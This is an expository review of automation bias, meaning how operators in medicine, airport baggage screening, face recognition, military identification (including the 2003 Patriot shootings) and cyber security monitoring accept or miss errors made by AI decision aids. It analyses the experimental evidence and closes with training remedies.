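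Siding with the AI was reasonable at first, because a physician who disagrees with it knows that one of them is wrong but not which. Suppose she knows that she is right 80% of the time and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. She should expect to disagree with it on about 22 recordings in 100, and to be wrong on 19 of those. In any single disagreement, then, the AI is more likely to be right. But when the AI is wrong every time, she disagrees with it on about eight recordings in ten. If the AI were as accurate as she believes, she would disagree with it that often in only about one of every 5,000 blocks of ten recordings.

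The warning is therefore the number of disagreements, which people are unlikely to track while they concentrate on the next heart. A computer could easily count them if the operator recorded her answer before seeing the advice. Judging first might then be more useful for monitoring the aid than for correcting it case by case. Schlicker and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed than a busy physician to detect a malfunction, because they can track results across many patients.

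It also matters whether operators can check anything when they disagree with the aid. In the alien puzzles, the AI's explanation named an intermediate symptom that participants could verify against the rules on the screen. The heart-sound AI gave only its conclusion, so a physician who disagreed could do little except play the recording again. Forming a judgment before seeing the advice probably helps most when a second look can show who is right, although no experiment has directly compared the two situations.

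### Monitoring without a first judgment

All these experiments presented one case at a time, with a clear beginning and a question to answer. An operator watching a radar screen or a wall of gauges has no clear point at which to make a judgment. The scene changes continuously, the right response is usually to do nothing, and nobody asks her to record that decision. The absence of an alert also acts as advice, because it suggests that nothing is wrong, and she receives that advice all the time. She can judge first only by searching the whole scene before the aid does, which is the work the aid was supposed to save her.

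A designer could try to get the operator's own judgment first by having the system prompt her for it now and then. Prompting only when the system had detected something would reveal that there was a problem, while prompts on a schedule would miss most events. With one prompt every ten minutes, a problem that stayed visible for 90 seconds would coincide with a prompt only 15% of the time, and the operator would still have to answer 48 prompts in an eight-hour shift.

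Delaying an alarm so that the operator can look for the problem herself would use up lead time. But the order of advice can still matter after the alarm, when she has to work out what is wrong. A chemical plant's aid could sound the alarm immediately but hide its diagnosis until she had named a likely cause or 20 seconds had passed. She would then look at the pressure and flow readings before seeing the aid's diagnosis, which might prevent some commission errors of the kind that students made in the life-support simulation. It would not prevent omission errors, because a problem that the aid misses sets off no alarm to prompt a diagnosis.

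## Baggage screening, surveillance and military identification

Airport screeners, border officers and air-defense crews look for rare targets, with seconds or minutes to decide, and a miss can kill many people. They seldom find out what they missed, because a passenger who gets a knife through a checkpoint or a traveler who crosses a border on someone else's passport doesn't report it. A screener learns of a false alarm as soon as someone opens the bag. Operators therefore learn from experience how often an aid raises false alarms, but not how often it misses a target.

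Airports partly make up for this with threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine adds a stored image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. Together with undercover tests, these added images raise the share of bags that seem to contain a prohibited item to about 2–4%. Threat image projection also gives screeners frequent feedback. Real threats are too rare to provide this, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains.

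### Overruled alarms at the checkpoint

European regulations allow passengers to leave laptops and other electronics in their bags if the checkpoint's explosives-detection system meets a certain standard. Lines move faster, but the X-ray images become more crowded and harder to read. The airport must also decide what screeners should do when the software frames part of an image. It can let them clear the bag if they judge from the image that the alarm is false, or it can require them to send every framed bag to a second search, where a colleague opens it or tests it for traces of explosive. Huegli and colleagues designed their 2022 experiment with 98 screeners to help airports choose.

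The software in that experiment framed 75% of the bombs and 9% of the other images, so it was correct for about 90% of images. Real systems of this standard detect 75–90% of explosives and give false alarms on 6–20% of harmless bags. The table uses the screeners' average responses to show what happened to the 16 bombs each aided screener saw.

| | Electronics in trays | Electronics in bags |
|---|---|---|
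| Framed, and the screener stopped the bomb | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Framed, but the screener cleared it | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Not framed, but the screener stopped it | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Not framed, and the screener cleared it | 2.4 | 3.3 |

The software drew frames around 12 of the 16 bombs, but the average screener stopped only 8.6 in trays and 6.2 in bags. The software had framed about two-thirds of the bombs that got through. Only 12 of the 46 frames marked a bomb, which gave screeners reason to doubt each alarm, though a one-in-four chance of a bomb is ample reason to open a bag. How much screeners said they trusted the software was not reliably related to how often they followed it.

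Huegli and colleagues therefore recommend a second search for every framed bag. If that search always found the bomb, detection would rise from 54% to 85% in trays and from 39% to 80% in bags. But staff would have to search about 30 more harmless items for every 384 images, or roughly one in 13. Newer computed tomography scanners would reduce this extra work, since they may bring the false alarm rate below 5%.

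Huegli and colleagues' conclusion that the software helps only when electronics are in trays is less well supported, because no screeners searched packed bags without it. With trays, aided screeners found more bombs than unaided ones, though they also raised nearly twice as many false alarms. Aided screeners found fewer bombs in packed bags than in trays, but this may mean only that packed bags are harder to search. They might have found even fewer there without the software.

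A second search also doesn't help with bombs that the software fails to frame, so Huegli and colleagues want screeners to keep inspecting every image. Many of those bombs may have been hard to see. Screeners missed 83% of the unframed bombs in laptops and 60% of those in other devices, although the frame was missing in both cases.

A later experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) analyzed 99 screeners who each checked 534 images of bags, 64 of which contained a bomb. The software again framed 75% of the bombs, but the screeners now found 90–93% of all the bombs. Even if they caught every framed bomb, they must have found at least 60% of the 16 unframed ones. In the 2022 study, the electronic devices had hidden the bombs' parts, whereas trained screeners usually detect bombs well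 from their wires, detonators and power sources. The later analysis left out seven screeners with unusually low detection rates, which would raise the average a little. Still, most screeners evidently found bombs they could recognize even when the software did not frame them.

### Frames in the wrong place

The 2025 experiment was mainly about a different risk, that a frame around a harmless object might distract the screener from a weapon elsewhere in the bag. Every screener saw 32 wrong frames. One group saw them all on bags with no prohibited item, another saw them all on bags with a gun or knife outside the frame, and a third saw half of each kind.

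Screeners' detection rate for knives was about 8 percentage points lower when some frames drew attention to the wrong place. In the group where all the wrong frames were of this kind, only half the knives were in framed bags. If the frames caused the whole difference, the detection rate for those knives must have been about 16 points lower. The difference was smaller for guns, which are easier to see. The 2022 experiment could not have detected this problem, because none of its images contained both a frame and a gun or knife.

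The screeners recognized many of these frames as mistakes, so they were not simply accepting bad advice. They may have stopped searching once they had dealt with the frame. Sending every framed bag to a second search would help here too, because a colleague who opens the bag can find the knife.

Flagging the whole bag without marking a location would avoid misplaced frames but lose much of the aid's benefit. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in visual inspection tasks*, tested these designs on 140 people who searched X-ray images of cabin luggage. Twenty had no aid. The others had an aid that flagged the bag, one that marked the exact spot, or one that they could switch between these two modes or turn off. Marking the spot clearly improved detection and speed, and more reliable aids led to better performance.

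The switchable aid brought no benefit. Participants used it only to choose the kind of help they preferred, not to turn help on when a bag was hard to search. These results concern overall performance, not how often people caught the aid's mistakes. Huegli and colleagues describe an earlier luggage experiment in which students benefited from correctly placed marks but missed most of the knives when a mark was in the wrong place.

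### Faces at the border and on camera

Face recognition software scores how similar two faces are and declares a match if the score passes a threshold. At a passport gate, it compares the traveler with the passport photograph. In camera surveillance, it can compare every passing face with a watchlist and alert an officer to any match. Suppose 20,000 people walk past a camera and ten of them are on the list. If the software detects eight of the ten and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, the officer gets 28 alerts, 20 of them false.

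To reject those 20, the officer has to compare faces he doesn't know. People get about 20–30% of such comparisons wrong in standard tests, and experience on the job does not reliably help. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on a system that screens passport applications for fraud. The software searched a large database and listed the most similar faces, and the user had to decide whether any of them showed the applicant. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces and more than 60% of the children's. Trained passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students.

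White and colleagues measured how well people chose from the software's list, but not how much the list misled them. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* reports a more direct test, in which participants saw pairs of faces with a correct label, a wrong label or a label that left the question unresolved. On unresolved pairs, participants were right 74–88% of the time when the faces matched and 40–69% of the time when the faces differed. They generally did worse when the label was wrong, so overruling a wrong identification was harder than making a correct one without help.

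Time pressure makes people follow such advice more often. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 Americans 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. After each pair disappeared, participants judged whether the faces matched, saw the software's answer and could then change their own. They knew that the software was right 92.3% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9% after they saw its answers, with the largest gain at two seconds, but remained well below the software's.

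The software was wrong on only six pairs, two at each time limit. On those pairs, its advice cut participants' accuracy by 44% of its initial level at two seconds, 45% at five seconds and 31% at ten. The differences between time limits were not statistically reliable, but two pairs per limit are too few to rule out a real effect. Hua and colleagues' counts imply that participants who disagreed with the software were only slightly more likely to give way when it was right (roughly half of cases) than when it was wrong (40%).

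This is partly because participants could not look at the faces again. They had to weigh the software's answer against their memory of a picture seen for a few seconds, so the experiment tested whether they would defer to the software rather than whether they would check its answer. A border officer usually still has the traveler and the passport in front of her and can compare them again.

Impostors are also harder to catch when they are rare. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, cite an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed nearly half of the mismatched pairs of faces when 10% of pairs were mismatched, but only a quarter when half were. Mueller and colleagues used the 10% rate in their own experiments with London residents. In two of these, 110 participants judged 160 pairs, first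 alone and then with the output of a real face recognition system. The system had judged every pair correctly, and participants knew that it had been over 99.9% accurate on similar tests.

None of the participants matched the system's perfect score. Those who saw only its verdict were as accurate as those who saw its similarity score, but they were more inclined to answer "match" and were overconfident on difficult pairs. At a border, this tendency would let more impostors through. The experiment showed that people rejected good advice, but it could not test whether they would catch bad advice because the system made no mistakes. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes five earlier experiments in which participants did badly at both, overturning correct decisions and failing to correct wrong ones.

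Mueller and colleagues point out that the same pairs of faces tend to be difficult for both people and face recognition software, so an officer is also a weaker safeguard than one would expect from their separate accuracy figures.

Participants in these experiments were shown two faces and asked to compare them, but a camera operator often has no such pair or prompt. When the software misses a wanted person in a crowd, no alert appears, so nothing prompts the operator to compare that face with the list. Measuring omission errors in surveillance would require an experiment in which operators watched a crowd, some with the software and some without.

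### A hostile ship on the radar

In military monitoring, an operator may have to watch how something behaves over time before identifying it. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, simulated this with 126 online participants in the United States. Each participant steered a ship among six others, one of which was hostile. The hostile ship either hunted the participant's ship by moving steadily closer or shadowed it by copying its movements. The other five moved independently of the participant's ship. About a quarter of the ships' moves were random, so a single suspicious move was weak evidence of hostility.

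Participants made between five and 35 moves before naming the hostile ship and its behavior. They did eight rounds alone, then 16 with an aid, then two more alone. From the sixth move on, the aid highlighted the ship whose movements best fitted hunting or shadowing. It became more accurate as it gathered evidence, and was right 87% of the time overall. Half the participants also saw its reasoning, for instance that one ship had shadowed them on 13 of the last 15 moves.

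The aid raised accuracy to 75%, compared with about 50% for unaided people in earlier versions of the task, and participants needed about 16 moves instead of 20. Patton and colleagues stress that 75% is still well below the aid's 87%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because participants had to get both the ship and its behavior right, while the aid only had to highlight the right ship. When participants chose the right ship, they also named the right behavior 93% of the time. This implies they found the right ship in about 81% of rounds, so the gap is closer to six points than twelve.

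When the aid highlighted the wrong ship, participants chose that ship 71% of the time. Patton and colleagues take this as evidence against blind acceptance, since 71% is well below the aid's accuracy of 87%. Participants agreed with the aid on 87% of all rounds, which implies that they followed about 89% of correct highlights. They could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, though they still accepted most of the bad advice.

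It is uncertain how much of that was automation bias. Nobody judged the same rounds without the aid, so the experiment can't show how often people would have picked the wrong ship anyway. The aid and the participants relied on the same noisy movements, and an innocent ship that happened to behave like a hunter could mislead both. A participant could also cause the aid's mistake by moving in the same direction as a patrolling ship, which then seemed to be copying her.

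Explaining the highlight did not help. Participants who saw the explanation followed 74% of the wrong highlights, compared with 68% for those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their overall accuracy was no better, although they trusted the aid more (5.49 against 5.03 on a seven-point scale). They seem to have read the explanation, because they paused longer when it first appeared. Patton and colleagues suggest that keeping track of six ships left participants little capacity to use it. The explanation also described behavior they could usually recognize themselves once they knew which ship to watch, and gave no information about the other five.

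In the last two rounds, without the aid, participants did worse than they had at the start, so practice with the aid had not taught them to do the task alone. Two rounds are too few to tell whether they had lost some skill or had just not yet gone back to tracking all the ships themselves.

### Cadets, civilians and wrong advice

The participants in the ship experiment were not sailors, and military training might make people harder to mislead. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested this with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wing taper, wing tip shape and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or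 wrong at random.

The comparison group came from a 2022 experiment by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn with 9,000 adults in nine countries, published in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Kahn and colleagues selected the 702 participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university, and analyzed only the easier images, where people could check the advice against what they had seen.

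When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to it in a predicted 8.3% of cases (95% confidence interval 4.4–12.1%) and the public in 18.2% (15.0–21.3%). These figures adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes toward AI. The paper's raw figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower because they are shares of all the easier cases with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. Both sets of figures measure commission errors. The experiment could not measure omission errors because participants who received no advice had no chance to change their answers.

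The difference looks real, but military training is only one possible reason for it. In the practice round, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly. The public identified 52%, about what guessing would give, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The statistical model adjusted for practice scores and showed no reliable link between them and following wrong advice, but five practice images are a rough measure of skill. The cadets were also volunteers from one American academy, and they took part three years after the public, when AI was more familiar. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove training caused the difference.

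The cadets may also have done better because they knew more about AI. Horowitz and Kahn had found that automation bias varied with people's background in AI much as overconfidence does in the Dunning–Kruger effect, where people who know a little overestimate what they know. The cadets may have known enough to be less prone to this, since 14% of them answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, compared with 0.3% of the original 9,000. But in the model that compared cadets with the public, background in AI did not reliably predict who followed wrong advice.

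Whether the adviser was described as an AI or a human analyst also made little difference. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of cases after advice from an AI and 6.1% after advice from a human analyst. For the public, the figures were 12.1% and 11.1%. Much of what Kahn and colleagues call automation bias may therefore be a general readiness to take advice. Testing mattered more to cadets, who switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when testing was still under way. It made little difference to the public.

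Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44% and 45% of the easier cases with AI advice. These figures are hard to interpret. Only about half of the advice was correct, so they would mean that people rejected nearly all the correct advice. The counts appear to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. If so, the figures don't show whether the cadets' resistance to bad advice also led them to ignore good advice.

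### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The cadets risked nothing by keeping their first answer, but a Patriot crew that wrongly dismisses a warning of an incoming missile may be killed. This makes the two friendly-fire shootings in the 2003 Iraq war harder to judge than an error in an experiment.

A British board of inquiry investigated the first of these, and the Ministry of Defence published its findings in 2004. On March 23, 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew queried the Tornado's identification equipment, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen. The board thought the equipment had most likely lost power.

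It also criticized many things outside the crew's control. The criteria for classifying a track as an anti-radiation missile were too broad. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the wider airspace. Their training had covered generic threats but not how to spot false alarms, and it had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew had about a minute to decide, longer than the 15 seconds that Cummings and colleagues give for vetoing the Patriot's automatic mode.

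In a 2005 report, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the whole war. A Patriot had also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on April 2, 2003, killing its pilot. The board found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly and that air-defense units had shared too little information. It also criticized the Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suited a heavy missile attack. But in this war, Patriots engaged ballistic missiles only nine times, while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. A computer that mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. The board wanted operators to have more oversight and control.

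Both inquiries found that crews had learned to trust the system, but described this as one of several failings in equipment, procedures and training. Later writers emphasized the operators' state of mind more. John Hawley, a psychologist who studied the Patriot for the US Army, blamed uncritical trust in automation, and other authors use the shootings as a standard example of automation bias.

The Tornado case fits that label only in part, because the crew had little contrary evidence. They did check, and the lack of a signal from the aircraft's identification equipment seemed to confirm the computer's output. They may still have relied on the computer more than its accuracy warranted, but their instructors had taught them to. Kahn and colleagues make the same distinction more generally, arguing that if soldiers trust an algorithm too much because they are following procedures, the fault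 lies with the organization and not with a bias in the soldiers.

A more skeptical crew might still have saved the Tornado. The British board concluded that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the crew could not have known that, and if the track had been a real missile, they might have died waiting.

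## Cyber security monitoring

A security operations center is the team that watches an organization's computers and networks for break-ins. Like baggage screeners, its analysts look for rare targets and seldom find out about the ones they missed. Sensors on laptops, servers and network connections raise an alert whenever activity matches a detection rule. An analyst then triages the alert, which means deciding whether it is harmless or needs investigation.

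*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes security monitoring at a large university, where two of the researchers worked regular shifts as analysts. When an alert reports a connection to a suspicious address, the analyst looks up the address in threat databases, searches the logs for the machine that contacted it, and traces that machine to its owner. Three analysts estimated that an ordinary alert took them 8 to 20 minutes by hand. Most of that time is spent copying values between systems, and very little is spent on the decision.

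Most alerts are harmless. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, drew a random sample of 93 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious, and only 11 (12%) were malicious. Figures for the whole workload of a security operations center come mostly from industry. The security vendor Vectra AI reported in 2023 that centers received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them, and considered 83% to be false alarms. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, a paper from the training company SANS, reports more than 3,000 a day. At ten minutes each, 4,484 alerts would keep 93 analysts busy for an eight-hour shift. Analysts under this pressure suffer from alert fatigue and learn to ignore whole classes of alert, as people do with any alarm that is usually false.

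Software has long sorted and ranked alerts for analysts. AI agents now also run searches, summarize the evidence and propose a verdict. According to *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026), a summary by the vendor Elastic, 79% of security operations centers use AI tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow.

Suppose an agent searches the logs for a suspicious connection, finds nothing because the center keeps those records elsewhere, and labels the alert harmless. If an intruder made the connection and the analyst closes the alert without looking further, she makes an omission error. The label has the same effect as the missing red frame at the X-ray machine. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), a study of 1,247 alerts, found that agents often dismissed real attacks when their searches returned no records.

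In one case from the university, an AI assistant reported malware on a computer that had only looked up its own public address on a legitimate website, which some malware also does. The assistant named a malware sample that the alert included only as reference material. The analyst closed the alert as harmless. An analyst who trusted the report and disconnected the computer would have made a commission error.

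### Many opinions and few counted errors

Most research on automation bias in security operations centers consists of reviews, surveys and observation. *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2024) reviews 48 articles and recommends that tools disclose how reliable they have been and how confident they are in each recommendation. *Humans and Automation*, another review, recommends automating well-defined processes and less severe threats first, and leaving ambiguous cases to analysts. *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers* (2024) proposes four conditions for adopting automation, including regular appraisal of its performance and training for analysts. These recommendations are reasonable inferences from other fields, but none of the three papers measured how often analysts accept a wrong verdict.

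Surveys record what analysts want and which problems they have noticed. Tilbury and Flowerday surveyed 720 analysts for *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* (2025) and found that they preferred tasks to be either fully human or fully automated. They had little desire for anything in between, which includes decision aids. In a 2026 SANS survey of 536 professionals, reported in Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026), 63% reported significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats. People who know that an aid makes mistakes can still miss them, as Skitka's students did.

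Experiments are scarcer. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) had people triage simulated alerts with an AI that was sometimes misleading. They report that participants who received correct advice early came to accept the AI's advice almost automatically, while those who saw early errors stayed skeptical. But they also state that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear how early experience could have differed. They do not report the number of participants or any statistical tests for these results, and some participants were not analysts.

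In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) measured workload as well as accuracy. Twelve analysts and 12 graduate students each triaged 16 alerts with four styles of AI explanation. Overall accuracy ranged from 65% to 82% depending on the style, and workload ratings ranged from 37.5 to 58.3 out of 100. Rajhans did not report how many of the AI's errors participants caught, and no participants worked without the AI.

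### Phishing emails that the agent wrongly cleared

Bono did count such errors in his experiment. Microsoft, which sells the agent he tested, had 167 professional analysts each judge 25 reported emails. The 52 analysts in the control group worked without the agent. Another 56 saw its verdict and could open a short explanation. The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono introduced some by switching its verdict and attaching a plausible justification. Each analyst's queue contained one malicious email that the agent marked as safe and one harmless email that it marked as malicious.

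| The agent's verdict | Correct answers with the agent | Correct answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", and right | 88% | 82% |
| "Malicious", but wrong | 46% | 52% |
| "Not malicious", and right | 86% | 65% |
| "Not malicious", but wrong | 54% | 83% |

Analysts with the agent missed 46% of the malicious emails it had cleared, while the control group missed 17% of the same kind. The two groups did not differ reliably on harmless emails that the agent had flagged as malicious. The agent therefore increased omission errors, with no clear sign that it increased commission errors.

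Overall, however, analysts did better with the agent. Weighting these percentages by the number of emails of each kind gives 83% correct answers with the agent and 68% without it. Almost all of the gain came from fewer false alarms. Both groups found about four of the five malicious emails in each queue, because analysts with the agent did slightly better on the ones it flagged and much worse on the one it cleared.

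Analysts who saw the agent's verdict appear to have missed more of the malicious emails it cleared mainly because they demanded more evidence before reporting an email. Among the cleared emails, they reported 54% of the malicious ones and 14% of the harmless ones, while the control group reported 83% and 35%. In signal detection terms, their criterion was higher, at +0.5 compared with −0.3 for the control group. Their sensitivity was about 1.2 compared with 1.3, so they were nearly as good at telling the emails apart. These estimates are rough because they pool many people's answers.

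That may have been sensible, because Bono had told them that the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were right 95% of the time, and they earned four points for identifying a malicious email and one for identifying a harmless one. The criterion that would have earned the most points was about +1.3, at which they would have missed even more malicious emails. They behaved as if missing an attack were about 11 times as bad as raising a false alarm. They still relied on the agent's "not malicious" verdicts too much for an organization in which one successful phishing email costs a hundred times as much as a needless check.

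The order of the emails may also have contributed. Analysts with the agent first saw the five emails it had flagged, and only one of the next 20 was malicious, so they could have become less watchful as targets grew rare. A third group of 59 analysts saw the same order without being told about the agent. Their miss rate on the cleared emails would have helped separate the effect of the order from that of the agent, but Bono reports this rate only for the other groups.

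Bono concludes that analysts should not review the emails the agent clears, since they tend to agree with it. Microsoft's product already closes those emails automatically. But analysts who saw an email the agent had wrongly cleared still caught the mistake 54% of the time, and automatic closing removes that chance to catch it. In the experiment, reviewing 20 cleared emails took about 36 minutes, or a little over an hour for each attack caught. (The paper labels the times per email as seconds, but they fit its totals only as minutes.) Whether an hour is too much depends on how much harm the attack would do and how often the agent is wrong in a given organization.

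### Asking a language model for explanations

In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to the language model GPT-4 during their work between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts used it mainly to make sense of evidence and to write. About 31% of queries were about computer commands, typically asking what a command did, and 22% asked for help with text. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious.

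Singh and colleagues interpret this as analysts preferring to make the decision themselves. The setup also encouraged them to do so. The model could not search the company's systems, and analysts were not allowed to give it confidential data, so it often lacked the context to reach a verdict. Analysts opened this adaptable aid in a browser when they wanted it, whereas many newer agents deliver a verdict on every alert.

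An analyst can also over-rely on an explanation. When asked about a command, the model often inferred its purpose and pointed out suspicious behavior. If it described a harmful command as routine maintenance and the analyst closed the alert without checking, the decision would be hers but would rest on a wrong explanation. Singh and colleagues did not measure how accurate the model's answers or the analysts' decisions were, so the study can't show how often this happened.

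### Why a 91% reuse rate is ambiguous

The assistant at the university did much more of the work. It read each alert, searched the logs and threat databases, and drafted the report for the analyst to file. Banstola and colleagues developed it during 14 months of fieldwork and offered it to experienced analysts for the last four months. Six of them used it on the 108 alerts in the analysis, and they chose which alerts to give it.

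The analysts reused some or all of the draft's text in 98 of the 108 reports (91%). They kept the assistant's verdict in 67% of cases and its recommended action in 69%. They evidently exercised some judgment. For example, they closed as harmless 15 alerts about a type of network tunnel that the assistant was unsure about but that they knew to be common among students.

But the 91% could reflect either justified trust or over-reliance. Suppose ten of the 108 drafts contained a serious error. The reuse rate would be the same whether the analysts caught every error by replacing those ten drafts with their own reports, or rejected ten sound drafts because they disliked the format and filed the ten faulty ones. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to investigate the alerts again without seeing the drafts, and count the errors that reached the final reports. Banstola and colleagues suggest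 such a check as future work.

Analysts also reused more of the drafts when only the layout changed. The median similarity between drafts and final reports was 70% under the original instructions and 94% under the revised ones. The two sets of alerts were small (38 and 15) and may have differed in other ways, but a better layout does not make an investigation more accurate.

The 36 verdicts that analysts changed are more informative. The paper's counts imply that 34 of the changes were to a less serious verdict. Analysts agreed with the assistant on all 38 alerts it called harmless, and closed them. If the assistant missed an attack, it was probably among those 38, and the analysts' agreement would have hidden it. Banstola and colleagues find it reassuring that analysts caught several mistakes, including an invented web domain. Those catches show that analysts checked some drafts, but not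 how many mistakes they missed.

Screenshots made the drafts easier to verify. The assistant's software captured them directly from the threat databases, so the language model could not invent them. They let an analyst confirm what a search found, but they help less when the assistant did not run the right search.

### Timing alerts by a submarine's workload

None of these systems adjusts its help to how busy the analyst is. In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) propose a submarine system that would do so. A sailor who already tracks nearby vessels and helps plan the use of weapons would also monitor a network of nearly a thousand devices. An AI would investigate the security alerts, and the system would decide which of the AI's conclusions the sailor should review. Conklin and colleagues have not tested the design.

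The system would estimate workload from data the submarine already records, which avoids attaching sensors to the crew. It would separately estimate exposure, the likelihood that current activity on outside connections could produce a real cyber attack. The proposed rules include:

- high workload if there is a torpedo in the water, a weapon is powered or someone has fallen overboard
- high workload at periscope depth, with more than 15 vessels being tracked, or after three or more maneuvers in an hour
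- low workload when the submarine is deep or the crew is training
- raised exposure whenever outside communications are active

High workload would raise the threshold for showing low-value alerts, and high exposure would lower it. The sailor would see more alerts during a routine communications period, when the crew has time and the network is open to attack, and fewer while the crew is evading a torpedo with no outside connection. If workload and exposure are both high, whether to show an alert would depend on how important it is and whether experts on shore can help. A system that measured only workload would handle that situation like the torpedo evasion and might hide an attack.

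For each alert, the system could handle it automatically, prompt the sailor to check the riskiest step in the AI's reasoning, request a full review, or send it ashore. Like other adaptive aids that model the task, it would estimate the same workload for a novice and an expert. An attacker could also get some alerts hidden by raising the estimated workload. Conklin and colleagues exclude several signals partly for this reason, but elsewhere they list the volume of alerts among the inputs.

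They also warn that the design could cause over-reliance. If the AI handles more alerts whenever the sailor is busy, she may get used to approving whatever it concludes, and complacency tends to be worse when people have several tasks. The system would therefore log every alert it handled automatically and regularly make the sailor review a sample.

Such samples may maintain the habit of checking, but they would rarely contain a mistake. If the AI wrongly dismissed one attack in every 1,000 alerts it handled, and the sailor reviewed 5% of them, she would see an average of one wrong dismissal for every 20,000 alerts the AI handled. The proposal also does not specify how large the samples should be or whether the reviews would continue during busy periods, when they would add to the workload the system is supposed to reduce.

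### The missing experiment

No experiment seems to have tested this design or any other way of timing help for security analysts. Such an experiment would give analysts a queue of alerts, and the experimenters would know which of the AI's verdicts were wrong. Alerts would arrive slowly in some sessions and quickly in others, with ratings and a secondary task to confirm that workload had changed. Some analysts would work without the AI. Others would see its verdict on every alert, only in busy periods, or only after giving their own. The main result would be the share of the AI's errors that each group caught, compared with how the unaided group judged the same alerts.

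Based on Bono's results, if each analyst again saw only one wrongly cleared attack, the experiment would need about 165 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in misses from 46% to 31%. Testing four forms of help at two levels of workload would take about 1,300 analysts. A center would need far fewer analysts if it planted simulated attacks with wrong AI verdicts in its ordinary queue over several months, much as airports add images of weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags.

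## Training, accountability and displays that explain the advice

An employer who can't change when an aid gives help can still try to change how people use it. Training can prepare operators for the aid's errors, accountability can give them a stronger reason to look for errors, a colleague can share the monitoring, and a display of the aid's reasoning can make errors easier to find. In experiments, these remedies often led people to check more or make better use of good advice, but less often helped them catch the aid's errors.

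### Warnings and practice failures

Skitka compared three kinds of training in a second experiment, in which 144 students flew four simulated flights with the same kind of monitoring aid as in her first. Some worked alone and others in pairs. She told one group that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and the map, and told another that they had to. A third group was also told that they had to check, but first learned that people tend to over-rely on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. Half of all the students saw the word "Verify" with every directive.

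Only the training that named the errors reduced how often crews followed the aid's wrong directives. Crews with this training followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives (43%), compared with 3.31 for crews that were required to check and 3.84 for crews that were allowed to check but not required to. The training did not help crews catch the six events that the aid failed to announce. Crews missed an average of 1.85 of these events. The "Verify" prompt had no reliable effect on either kind of error.

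Training may have reduced only commission errors because a directive from the aid shows the operator when to check, and she gets no such cue when the aid is silent. To avoid omission errors, she has to watch the gauges and the map for the whole flight, and knowing about the problem does not give her more time to do so.

Warnings can also increase checking without improving decisions. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), 93 people, mostly psychology students, chose five of ten job applicants for each of two positions. A dashboard rated the applicants, but for each position it overrated two and underrated one. One group read a warning that similar systems make errors and an instruction to check all the relevant information. For the first position, this group opened an average of 15.2 detailed pages about the applicants, compared with 8.3 for a group with only basic instructions.

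On average, the warned group chose 4.4 of the five suitable applicants for each position, while the other group chose 4.1 for the first and 4.5 for the second. Neither difference was reliable, yet the warned group rated their own decisions more highly. Both groups did so well that a warning could hardly have improved their scores. The scores also measured overall performance, not how many of the dashboard's errors people caught.

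Seeing an aid fail seems to reduce overreliance more than reading a warning that it might. In Manzey's life-support experiment, where every student had received a warning, those who had also seen the aid fail early on were less likely to follow its final wrong diagnosis. Kupfer and colleagues describe other process-control studies in which people who experienced aid failures in training later relied on the aid less. An instructor would have to point out any failure a trainee missed, or the trainee would conclude that the aid had been right.

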